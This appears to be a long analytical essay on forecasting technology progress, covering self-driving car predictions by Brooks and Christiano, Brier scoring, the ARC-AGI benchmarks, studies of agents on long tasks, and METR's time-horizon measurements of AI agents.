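Brooks mostly forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast can fail only by being too pessimistic. For example, he predicted that no US freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, and he marked the prediction technically correct. But he admitted that he had expected such lanes and that nobody seemed to be working on them.

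An executive's deadline can fail only by being too optimistic. Brooks keeps a slide of predictions that major executives had made by March 2017, and he reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none came true on time. Comparing his hits with their misses would be a mistake, because the two kinds of forecast are exposed to different errors. Keenable's list has the same problem. Only two of its 44 failures were too pessimistic, but skeptics seldom name a date by which their view could fail, so a list of expired deadlines will include few of their forecasts.

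Brooks's forecast of ten cities no earlier than 2025 did well, although he had imagined cars that people would also drive themselves at other times. He also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026, when Waymo had five cities and had promised five more, he thought it unlikely that the company would then quintuple its total in 2027. Waymo has already passed ten, with 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 later that month. The forecast will probably still hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its total in the remaining 15 months. The margin would be smaller if suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler, which are also among the 100 biggest cities, counted separately from Phoenix.

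Only the 2032 forecast did badly. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described and arrived eight years early. He still doesn't score the forecast as a plain miss, because remote workers help the cars, which he says nobody expected when companies promised driverless taxis.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. A fleet with a driver in every car wouldn't have failed this way, because no car would have had to wait for a remote worker.

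However, Brooks didn't always require a taxi to work without remote help. When he challenged Musk's claim about a million robotaxis in May 2019, he set three conditions: no human safety driver in the car, members of the public choosing the destination and paying for the ride, and regular streets shared with human drivers. Waymo met all three in San Francisco in 2024. By the standard he applied to Tesla, his forecast was about eight years too pessimistic.

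Some more recent skepticism became outdated faster. In January 2024, a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that skeptics had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise. Waymo kept driving and opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, was years away from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab joined Tesla's Austin service that September.

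### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, made a forecast that is easier to score because he gave a probability. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride service would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets.

At the time he thought the chance was 60%. At that probability, an even bet returns an average profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. He accepted this thin margin because he wanted to state his position and make as many bets as possible. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. His main reason was the general one that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. He lowered his estimate to between 50% and 60% in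 mid-2017 and to below 50% by 2018.

He clearly lost, since even a generous count fell well short of ten cities. In July 2023 he counted only Phoenix as a likely success, and he dated that to 2022, when the service reached the city itself, rather than to 2020, when it opened in the suburbs. Some readers pointed out that Cruise was operating in several other cities. Others replied that Cruise had waiting lists and that many of its San Francisco customers could ride only at night and in half the city.

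Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A common way to test such judgments is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the right probability was 35% |
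| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The ten cities didn't open in time, so the forecasts scored 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, with the 10% forecast by far the best. A forecast of 0% would have scored even better, though nobody in 2016 had grounds for certainty. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, whether or not the forecaster had good reasons for it.

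The last column is closer to what Christiano meant. Suppose that *q* is the probability a well-informed person should have given in 2016. A forecast of *p* then has an average Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for everybody, so forecasters' average scores differ only by the squared distance between *p* and *q*. If *q* was 35%, the middle of Christiano's revised range, then 60% and 10% are both 25 points away and equally bad. His remark follows from his revised estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate. Someone who thinks *q* was 15% should conclude that 10% was a good forecast.

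The outcome is some evidence about *q*. A failure is 2.25 times as likely if the right probability was 10% as if it was 60% (0.9 divided by 0.4), so someone who started evenly split between those two numbers should now put about 69% on the lower one. Between 10% and 30%, the ratio is only about 1.3, which moves an even split to 56% on 10%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between 10% and 30% would take 20 to 26 independent questions of this kind, on average. Christiano's dozen bets don't help, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

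A yes-or-no score also ignores how close the forecast came. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, about two years and seven months after the deadline. That is a moderate error for a forecast made almost ten years earlier. It somewhat favors people who said 30% over people who said 10%, unless the 10% group also expected the ten cities to come soon after 2023.

### Christiano's second forecast

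When Christiano wrote about the lost bets in July 2023, a reader asked whether he would bet at even odds on July 2028, and he said yes. He gave a median of 2.5 years, or until late January 2026, before the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how unstable the number was.

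The date on which the tenth city opened depends on what counts as a city and what counts as open.

| Test | Tenth city | Time after the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan areas, including those open only to invited riders | February 24, 2026 | About 2 years 7 months |
| The 50 largest cities, with San José counted separately from San Francisco | February 24, 2026 | About 2 years 7 months |
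| The 50 largest cities, with the Bay Area counted once | By September 1, 2026 | At most 3 years 1 month |
| Open to anyone without an invitation | By October 14, 2026 | At most 3 years 3 months |

The February date comes from Waymo's simultaneous launch in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The Associated Press's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) said the launch brought the service to ten metropolitan markets. Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities, so San José has to be counted in its place. Waymo explained in *Ready to Ride* (2026) that it would invite riders in batches from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app.

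Waymo stopped requiring invitations one city at a time. Its *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) announced the change for Miami and Orlando in April. Dallas followed on August 4 and Houston later that month (Taylor, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*, 2026). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Those three bring the total to exactly ten cities, not counting Austin and Atlanta, where customers book through Uber and may get a human driver. Including those two puts the total above ten.

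Christiano's median was therefore one to nine months early, depending on the test, which is very good for a forecast of this length. But he had an easier question to answer in 2023 than in 2016. In 2016 he was extrapolating from cars with safety drivers, while by 2023 he could observe a driverless service in one city and estimate how quickly it would spread. He also had to look only two or three years ahead, and one accurate median could be luck.

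Some of the original bets set a stricter condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. The bettors would calculate coverage by multiplying the share of days on which the weather let the cars run by the share of commuters' homes and workplaces inside the service area. Christiano's median forecast for reaching ten such cities was 3.5 years, or late January 2027.

Fewer than ten cities probably meet that test so far. Nobody publishes the share of commutes covered, but the service areas are often small. Service in Orlando opened to everyone with 60 square miles, according to WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026), and in San Diego with about 50, in a city of more than 300. Jobs cluster downtown, so a small area can include many workplaces but leave out most homes. Coverage is growing quickly, though. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo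 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported expansions within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. If January passes without ten qualifying cities, the forecast won't have been a bad one, since a good median should be too early about half the time.

### Whether experts were too optimistic

Christiano disputes the common view that experts were wildly optimistic about driverless cars. Almost everyone he talked to around 2016, in technology companies, universities and the car industry, thought a forecast of 50% was too high, and the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of optimism comes from vague headlines, company valuations and Musk. Valuations are weak evidence of optimism because investors can pay a lot for a small chance of success. A company that would be worth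 $100 billion if it succeeded, and nothing otherwise, is worth about $10 billion if its chance of success is one in ten.

But Brooks calls the 2017 predictions "wildly overoptimistic". The two accounts are compatible because Brooks's slide shows what executives announced in public, while Christiano was reporting what engineers and researchers told him in private.

Neither sample is representative. Someone looking for people to bet against will hear mostly from those who disagree with him, and a slide of executives' predictions leaves out the executives who didn't make any.

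Surveys give a fairer picture, and they mostly support Christiano. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would drive a truck better than a person was 2027. A commercial taxi service in ten cities also needs permits, vehicles and customers, so the typical respondent probably didn't expect one by 2023. People closer to the industry were cautious too. At a 2014 symposium on automated vehicles, more than half of the experts polled said they wouldn't trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school until 2030 at the earliest.

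These surveys asked what the technology could do or whether people would trust it, not about ten cities. They also don't show that everyone with inside knowledge forecast accurately. Urmson had run the most advanced project in the field for years, and his 2018 forecast was too high by at least a factor of ten.

Betting markets later showed a similar split between publicity and careful forecasts. Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025 for invited riders, many of them fans with large online followings, and investors celebrated. Fortune (2025) reported that traders on a prediction market put the chance of Tesla opening the service to all Austin residents by the end of July at less than one in three. Tesla did not open it to them by that date. The traders had a written definition of a launch and stood to lose money if they were wrong.

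The record supports the narrower conclusion that the dates company leaders publicly predicted were much too early. A forecaster who treats those dates as "what experts expected" will conclude that expert opinion is worth little, but the available surveys suggest that ordinary researchers were roughly right, or at least much closer.

### Why the dates slipped

The most common technical mistake was to treat a good demonstration as a nearly finished product. Brooks heard the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that his vehicle had driven itself on the autobahn near Munich at 90 kilometers an hour. Waymo first offered the public driverless freeway rides 38 years later. Brooks attributes the delay to rare driving situations.

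Intervention rates would have corrected the impression that driverless cars were almost ready. In 2019 Uber was still far from its target of one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles. Even at that rate, a car driven 13,000 miles a year would need a thousand interventions a year. Christiano concluded from his lost bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than he could see from outside the field.

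Vague definitions made some errors look larger and hid others. In one account of his 2019 announcement, Musk promised a million cars with self-driving hardware, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". Tesla could build the hardware on schedule without getting any closer to that reliability, but a headline about "a million robotaxis" combines the two promises. The first driverless taxi service in a major city arrived in 2020, 2022 or not at all, depending on whether suburbs count and whether remote help disqualifies it. Brooks avoided most of this ambiguity in his challenge to Musk by writing down his conditions 19 months before the deadline.

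Executives also had reasons to name early dates. Brooks argues that Musk's predictions raised Tesla's share price, and that Musk made new ones after the old ones failed. An early date can attract investors and engineers, and missing it does a company little harm if its competitors miss theirs too. The executives need not have been lying, since people who believe in early dates are more likely to start driverless car companies and reporters are more likely to quote them.

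Regulation slowed some launches, especially in California, but it can't explain most of the delay. Arizona and Texas let companies run cars without drivers for most of this period. If permits had been the main obstacle, driverless services would have spread through those states years before they did. The strictest intervention, California's suspension of Cruise, followed a crash that the software made worse, so technical failure caused part of the regulatory delay.

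The pandemic's effect is harder to judge. Christiano considers it a major setback for ride-hailing, and Waymo did suspend its Phoenix service for several months in 2020. Brooks doesn't accept it as an excuse, arguing that optimistic forecasts fail precisely because forecasters leave out the unexpected. He is right about the probability, since a seven-year forecast should allow for a shock of that size, whatever its cause. The pandemic also can't explain the deadlines that passed before 2020. To have decided Christiano's bet on its own, it would have had to delay the tenth city by about two years and seven months.

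## Tests built to get harder: ARC-AGI and controlled experiments

The history of driverless cars can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because companies decided where to drive next for commercial and legal reasons as well as technical ones. Test designers have more control over what gets harder. The best-known tests designed to get harder are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), which are meant to be easy for people and hard for the AI systems of their day. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has released the other two.

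| Test | What a task looks like | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule, which the solver applies to a new grid | A different rule in every puzzle, so memorized answers don't help |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same format, but with several rules to combine or apply in sequence | Longer chains of reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | A turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid, with several levels and no instructions | Hidden rules and goals, and many actions in a row |

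People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first test and five minutes for one from the second, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the third test, the model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and has to discover from the results what the keys do and what counts as winning.

The third test is much closer to real work than the first, but it still lacks most of what makes real work difficult. No colleagues interfere, mistakes do no lasting damage, and the software immediately detects whether a level is finished.

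The order of difficulty of the three tests for AI is partly guaranteed, because the foundation designs each new test around what current systems still can't do. Human solving time provides an independent way to rank the first two tests but not the third, because people finish most of its games in a few minutes. The scores are more informative about transfer and timing than about the order of difficulty.

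### Scores on the three tests

| Test | System | Date | Setup | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | 2020 | Program search with hand-written rules | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | December 2024 | Limited computing | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | December 2024 | About 170 times as much computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 as released | April 2025 | Medium reasoning setting | 53% |
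| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 as released | May 2025 | Medium reasoning setting | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Model alone | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Model alone | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, best of four models | March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
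| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports the 3%. ARC Prize verified the score for Opus 4.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 95.8% from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the November scores on the third test.

A high score on one version of ARC-AGI did not carry over to the next. The released o3 solved about half the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and almost none on ARC-AGI-2. The preview version of o3 is a worse basis for comparison because OpenAI had trained it on some of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar drop a year later. Google reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, and the model scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 the following month.

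ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions to finish a level and the AI takes *a*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of only 1/15, so a model that finished just the first level of every game, with twice the human number of actions, would score about 1.7%. All four models tested at launch scored less than a third of that, so their low scores reflect failure at the games, not just inefficient play.

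But models improved quickly on each new test. Reaching 75% took just over five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most 11 months on ARC-AGI-2, and about eight months on ARC-AGI-3. The last figure is based on the 81.2% that Faisal reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup. Forecasters who expected a test to last for years because scores were near zero were wrong twice. A new test's first scores are low partly by design, so they are weak evidence of how much work remains.

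Three tests aren't enough to establish a trend, and the speed-up has more than one possible explanation. AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2020, and AI companies gave the later tests much more attention.

### What the adapted setup changes

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the grid and passes on its moves. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted version, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets long.

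ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one, which also cost less to run ($19,000 instead of $26,000). Depending on the reasoning setting, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but it never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one. The standard harness therefore seems to test both how well a model works out the game and how well it writes notes to itself.

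This complicates comparisons over time. The rise from under 1% in March to 70.3% in November is a roughly like-for-like comparison, but the rise from under 1% to 100% reflects both a better model and a better harness. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder, partly because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Some early failures may therefore have been memory failures that a different harness would have fixed.

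It also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score, but Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of it in the standard harness. A contest system built around a smaller open model also beat Astra's standard score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for agents that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

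I think the adapted score is the better guide to what a customer will get, since anyone deploying an agent would use its developer's memory features. The standard score is better for comparing companies. Forecasters who plot one line through both scores will see a jump that the models alone did not produce.

In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, so "Humans can solve 100%" doesn't mean that a typical person would. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't consider it proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of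 ordinary computer tasks.

### Training towards a test

A benchmark score is useful to forecasters because it indicates a wider ability. Developers can weaken that connection by training on the same kind of task as the test. Private test sets prevent them from copying the answers, but they can still have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, almost any new one will resemble something the model has practiced, so the model can solve it without the ability the test was supposed to measure, which is handling unfamiliar problems.

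The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses. The model had clearly seen a lot of ARC data, but this doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

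A very small model provides stronger evidence that a system can score well without broad ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Opus 4.5, which can also write software and draft contracts, had scored 37.6% a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different sets of puzzles. Still, nobody would expect a model of that size to do much besides these puzzles.

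People can also build knowledge of a test into the harness. The foundation hired researchers to design harnesses around three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The average of the two scores with the harness, about 49%, would misrepresent the model's performance on both games.

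The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. GPT-6 Astra earned its 99.9% on private games, so it can't simply have memorized the public ones. Companies could still train on large numbers of invented games, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from that. Some of the improvement was surely general, since the models that improved on ARC-AGI-2 also became much better at programming over the same period.

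### Lengthening tasks under control

ARC's designers changed several things between tests, so the scores can't show which change lowered performance. Other researchers have varied one kind of difficulty at a time, most often the length of the task.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They either inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check, or joined several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet coped fairly well with small extensions and then failed abruptly. If every step had the same chance of failure, success would fall fastest at the start, so the abrupt drop suggests that individual steps became less reliable as the task grew. (An extension could add more than one step, which may account for part of the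 drop.)

The drop came at different points in different settings. Agents on websites failed after very small extensions, and the robot did badly after almost any extension. The operating-system and database agents lasted longer. Ranking these environments by number of steps alone would therefore get their order of difficulty wrong.

Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the failures into seven types: misreading the environment, misreading the instructions, false assumptions, bad planning, forgetting a constraint, building on an earlier error, and running out of memory. The model agreed well with a human on 40 sample failures, although two human experts agreed with each other less closely. Planning and memory problems accounted for more of the failures as tasks got longer. In one example, an agent filtered a shop's listings to new items but, after a long series of clicks, added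 a refurbished one to the cart, even though the instruction was still in its input.

A larger experiment measured the decline more precisely, though on older and weaker models. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks that a program could score exactly. In the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each point to reveal the next. The table shows how often four of the models reached the end.

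| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

If Qwen's failure rate per step had stayed constant, its success rate would have fallen from 87% at 8 steps to about 76% (0.87 squared) at 16, but it fell to 13%. The rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini all had perfect scores at four steps, so a test that stopped there would not have shown any difference between them.

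In the other three tasks, Mittal also gave agents a shortened record of what they had done. Each doubling of length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full record and by half with the shortened one. Zhao found that longer inputs make models less accurate, but that experiment lengthened the assignment, while Mittal's removed the agent's own earlier work. Losing that work appears to do more harm than having a longer input, which fits what happened when the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a model's reasoning.

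Longer runs can also improve results. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and optimization. Agents work on each for at least 12 hours and can submit attempts for scoring along the way. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points on 17 of the tasks when it worked continuously for 12 hours. When the experimenters split the same time into six fresh two-hour runs and kept the best result, it averaged 36.1. Extra attempts alone would have helped the shorter runs just as much, so the agent was learning from its experience.

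EdgeBench records the best score so far, which can't fall, so it would hide a late collapse. But some real work is also fairly judged by its best result. In one run, an agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The failures did little harm because the agent could keep its best version. In Mittal's chain, however, one mistake usually ruined the run. How long an agent can usefully work therefore depends heavily on whether it gets feedback and can undo mistakes.

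The average over many tasks was also far more predictable than any one task. The ByteDance researchers used only the first 6.5 hours of results to forecast each model's average score for the rest of the 12 hours, with a typical error of less than one point. Scores on single tasks stayed flat for long periods and jumped suddenly. A forecaster can therefore be right about the average and still have little idea whether an agent will finish a particular task.

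### Which abilities fail first

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied how agents of different strength fail at the same tasks, rather than making the tasks longer. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Newer models would probably do better, so the pattern of failures is of more lasting interest than the rate.

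They arranged the failures in five levels, from the most basic ability to the most advanced.

| Level | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Tool use | Entering "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID number |
| Planning | Searching orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| Adaptability | Searching for "Vortex Labs", finding nothing, and not trying "VortexLabs" |
| Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Searching orders from 2024 when the instructions gave the year as 2025 |
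| Common sense | Not recognizing a refund request as a return, although the customer said the package had arrived |

Weak models mostly failed at the first two levels and strong models at the last two. This supports the order claim less than it seems to, because Ritchie and colleagues derived the order from the same failures it describes, and they give examples rather than counts for each level. A weak model that can't search the database also never gets far enough to show whether it has common sense, so the experiment can't distinguish between a model that lacks the higher ability and one that never had the chance to use it.

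They also note that the levels overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, invented a customer's email address, a groundedness error, and then recovered by searching another way. The authors work at Surge AI, which supplied the simulated shop, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that such environments reveal what agents lack. A better test would check the order of the levels on new models and a different kind of job.

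### Predicting results on a new benchmark

Forecasters assume that results on familiar tasks predict results on unfamiliar ones. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with four programming benchmarks. The researchers fitted a statistical model to three of them and used it to predict which tasks agents would solve on the fourth.

Their method comes from the theory behind school exams. Each AI model has an ability *m*, each scaffold (the software and tools around the model) has an ability *s*, and each task has a difficulty *d*. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(*m* + *s* − *d*))). This is 50% when the combined ability equals the difficulty, and 73% when the combined ability is one unit higher than the difficulty.

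Nobody has attempted the tasks on a new benchmark, so the researchers had to estimate their difficulty without past results. They had a language model grade every task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, then used the three known benchmarks to learn how those features relate to difficulty. The grading model could see each problem, its correct solution and the tests for checking solutions.

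They measured accuracy as the probability that the method assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The simple baseline in the table uses only each model's average success rate. The ceiling is the score from the same kind of statistical model fitted with the fourth benchmark's results included.

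| Held-out benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction from the other three | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing and extending software) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO (making programs run faster) | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictions closed a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Difficulty therefore transfers to some extent between neighboring kinds of programming, but the predictions missed most of what makes one task harder than another on a new benchmark. They were much better for new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold on a familiar benchmark, scoring 0.93 and 0.92 on the two benchmarks where the researchers could test this.

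Real forecasts would be harder in several ways. Someone planning to give an agent a job rarely has the finished solution to show the grader. The accuracy measure concerns ranking, so a method could order every task correctly and still greatly overestimate the overall success rate. Ge and colleagues also had to leave out any agent whose model or scaffold was missing from the other benchmarks, so they didn't test predictions about future models, which the timing claim concerns. They do cite a finding that may help. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty on this scale rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task, and METR ranks the tasks in its suite by that time.

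## Measuring software agents by the length of task they can finish

A score on ARC-AGI or a programming benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much work either could do. METR reports a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR has measured models released since 2019, so its results are the longest record available for checking the timing claim for AI agents.

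### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with software tasks that a program can score. In the original paper of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used 170 such tasks, which take humans from a second to 30 hours.

| Example task | Human time |
| --- | --- |
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
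| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Next, METR times people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person 30 minutes and another 120 minutes counts as an hour long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

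Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times (six in more recent work), and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, METR bases the pass mark on what people achieved. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar tasks, so that a large group doesn't dominate the result.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

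*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/*β*).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so the slope *β* is ln(4)/ln(5.5), or about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

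This curve falls more gradually than the one Ord derived from a constant chance of failure per minute. With the same 50% horizon, Ord's assumption would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 25. Wide variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length could explain the gap, since an agent would then fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

The 80% horizon is the less trustworthy of the two numbers. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, its curve can flatten, which lowers its 80% horizon even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

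The curve can also fit badly near the 50% point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original March 2025 results, had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, yet it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) gives this example and objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 tasks in the range that mattered.

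### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a work week |

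These figures come from different versions of METR's task set and analysis, so small differences between them mean little. For example, METR has published both 92 and 110 minutes for o3.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. o3 was already well above the trend line, and the researchers noted that progress might have sped up in 2024.

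Later data supported that suspicion. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar speed-up on several other measures of AI progress, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up might be smaller where answers are hard to check, since developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers.

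METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original results had depended mostly on tasks of eight hours or less, and the best models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. The new version removed flawed tasks and added longer ones, for a total of 228. It estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes as growth of about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the original trend.

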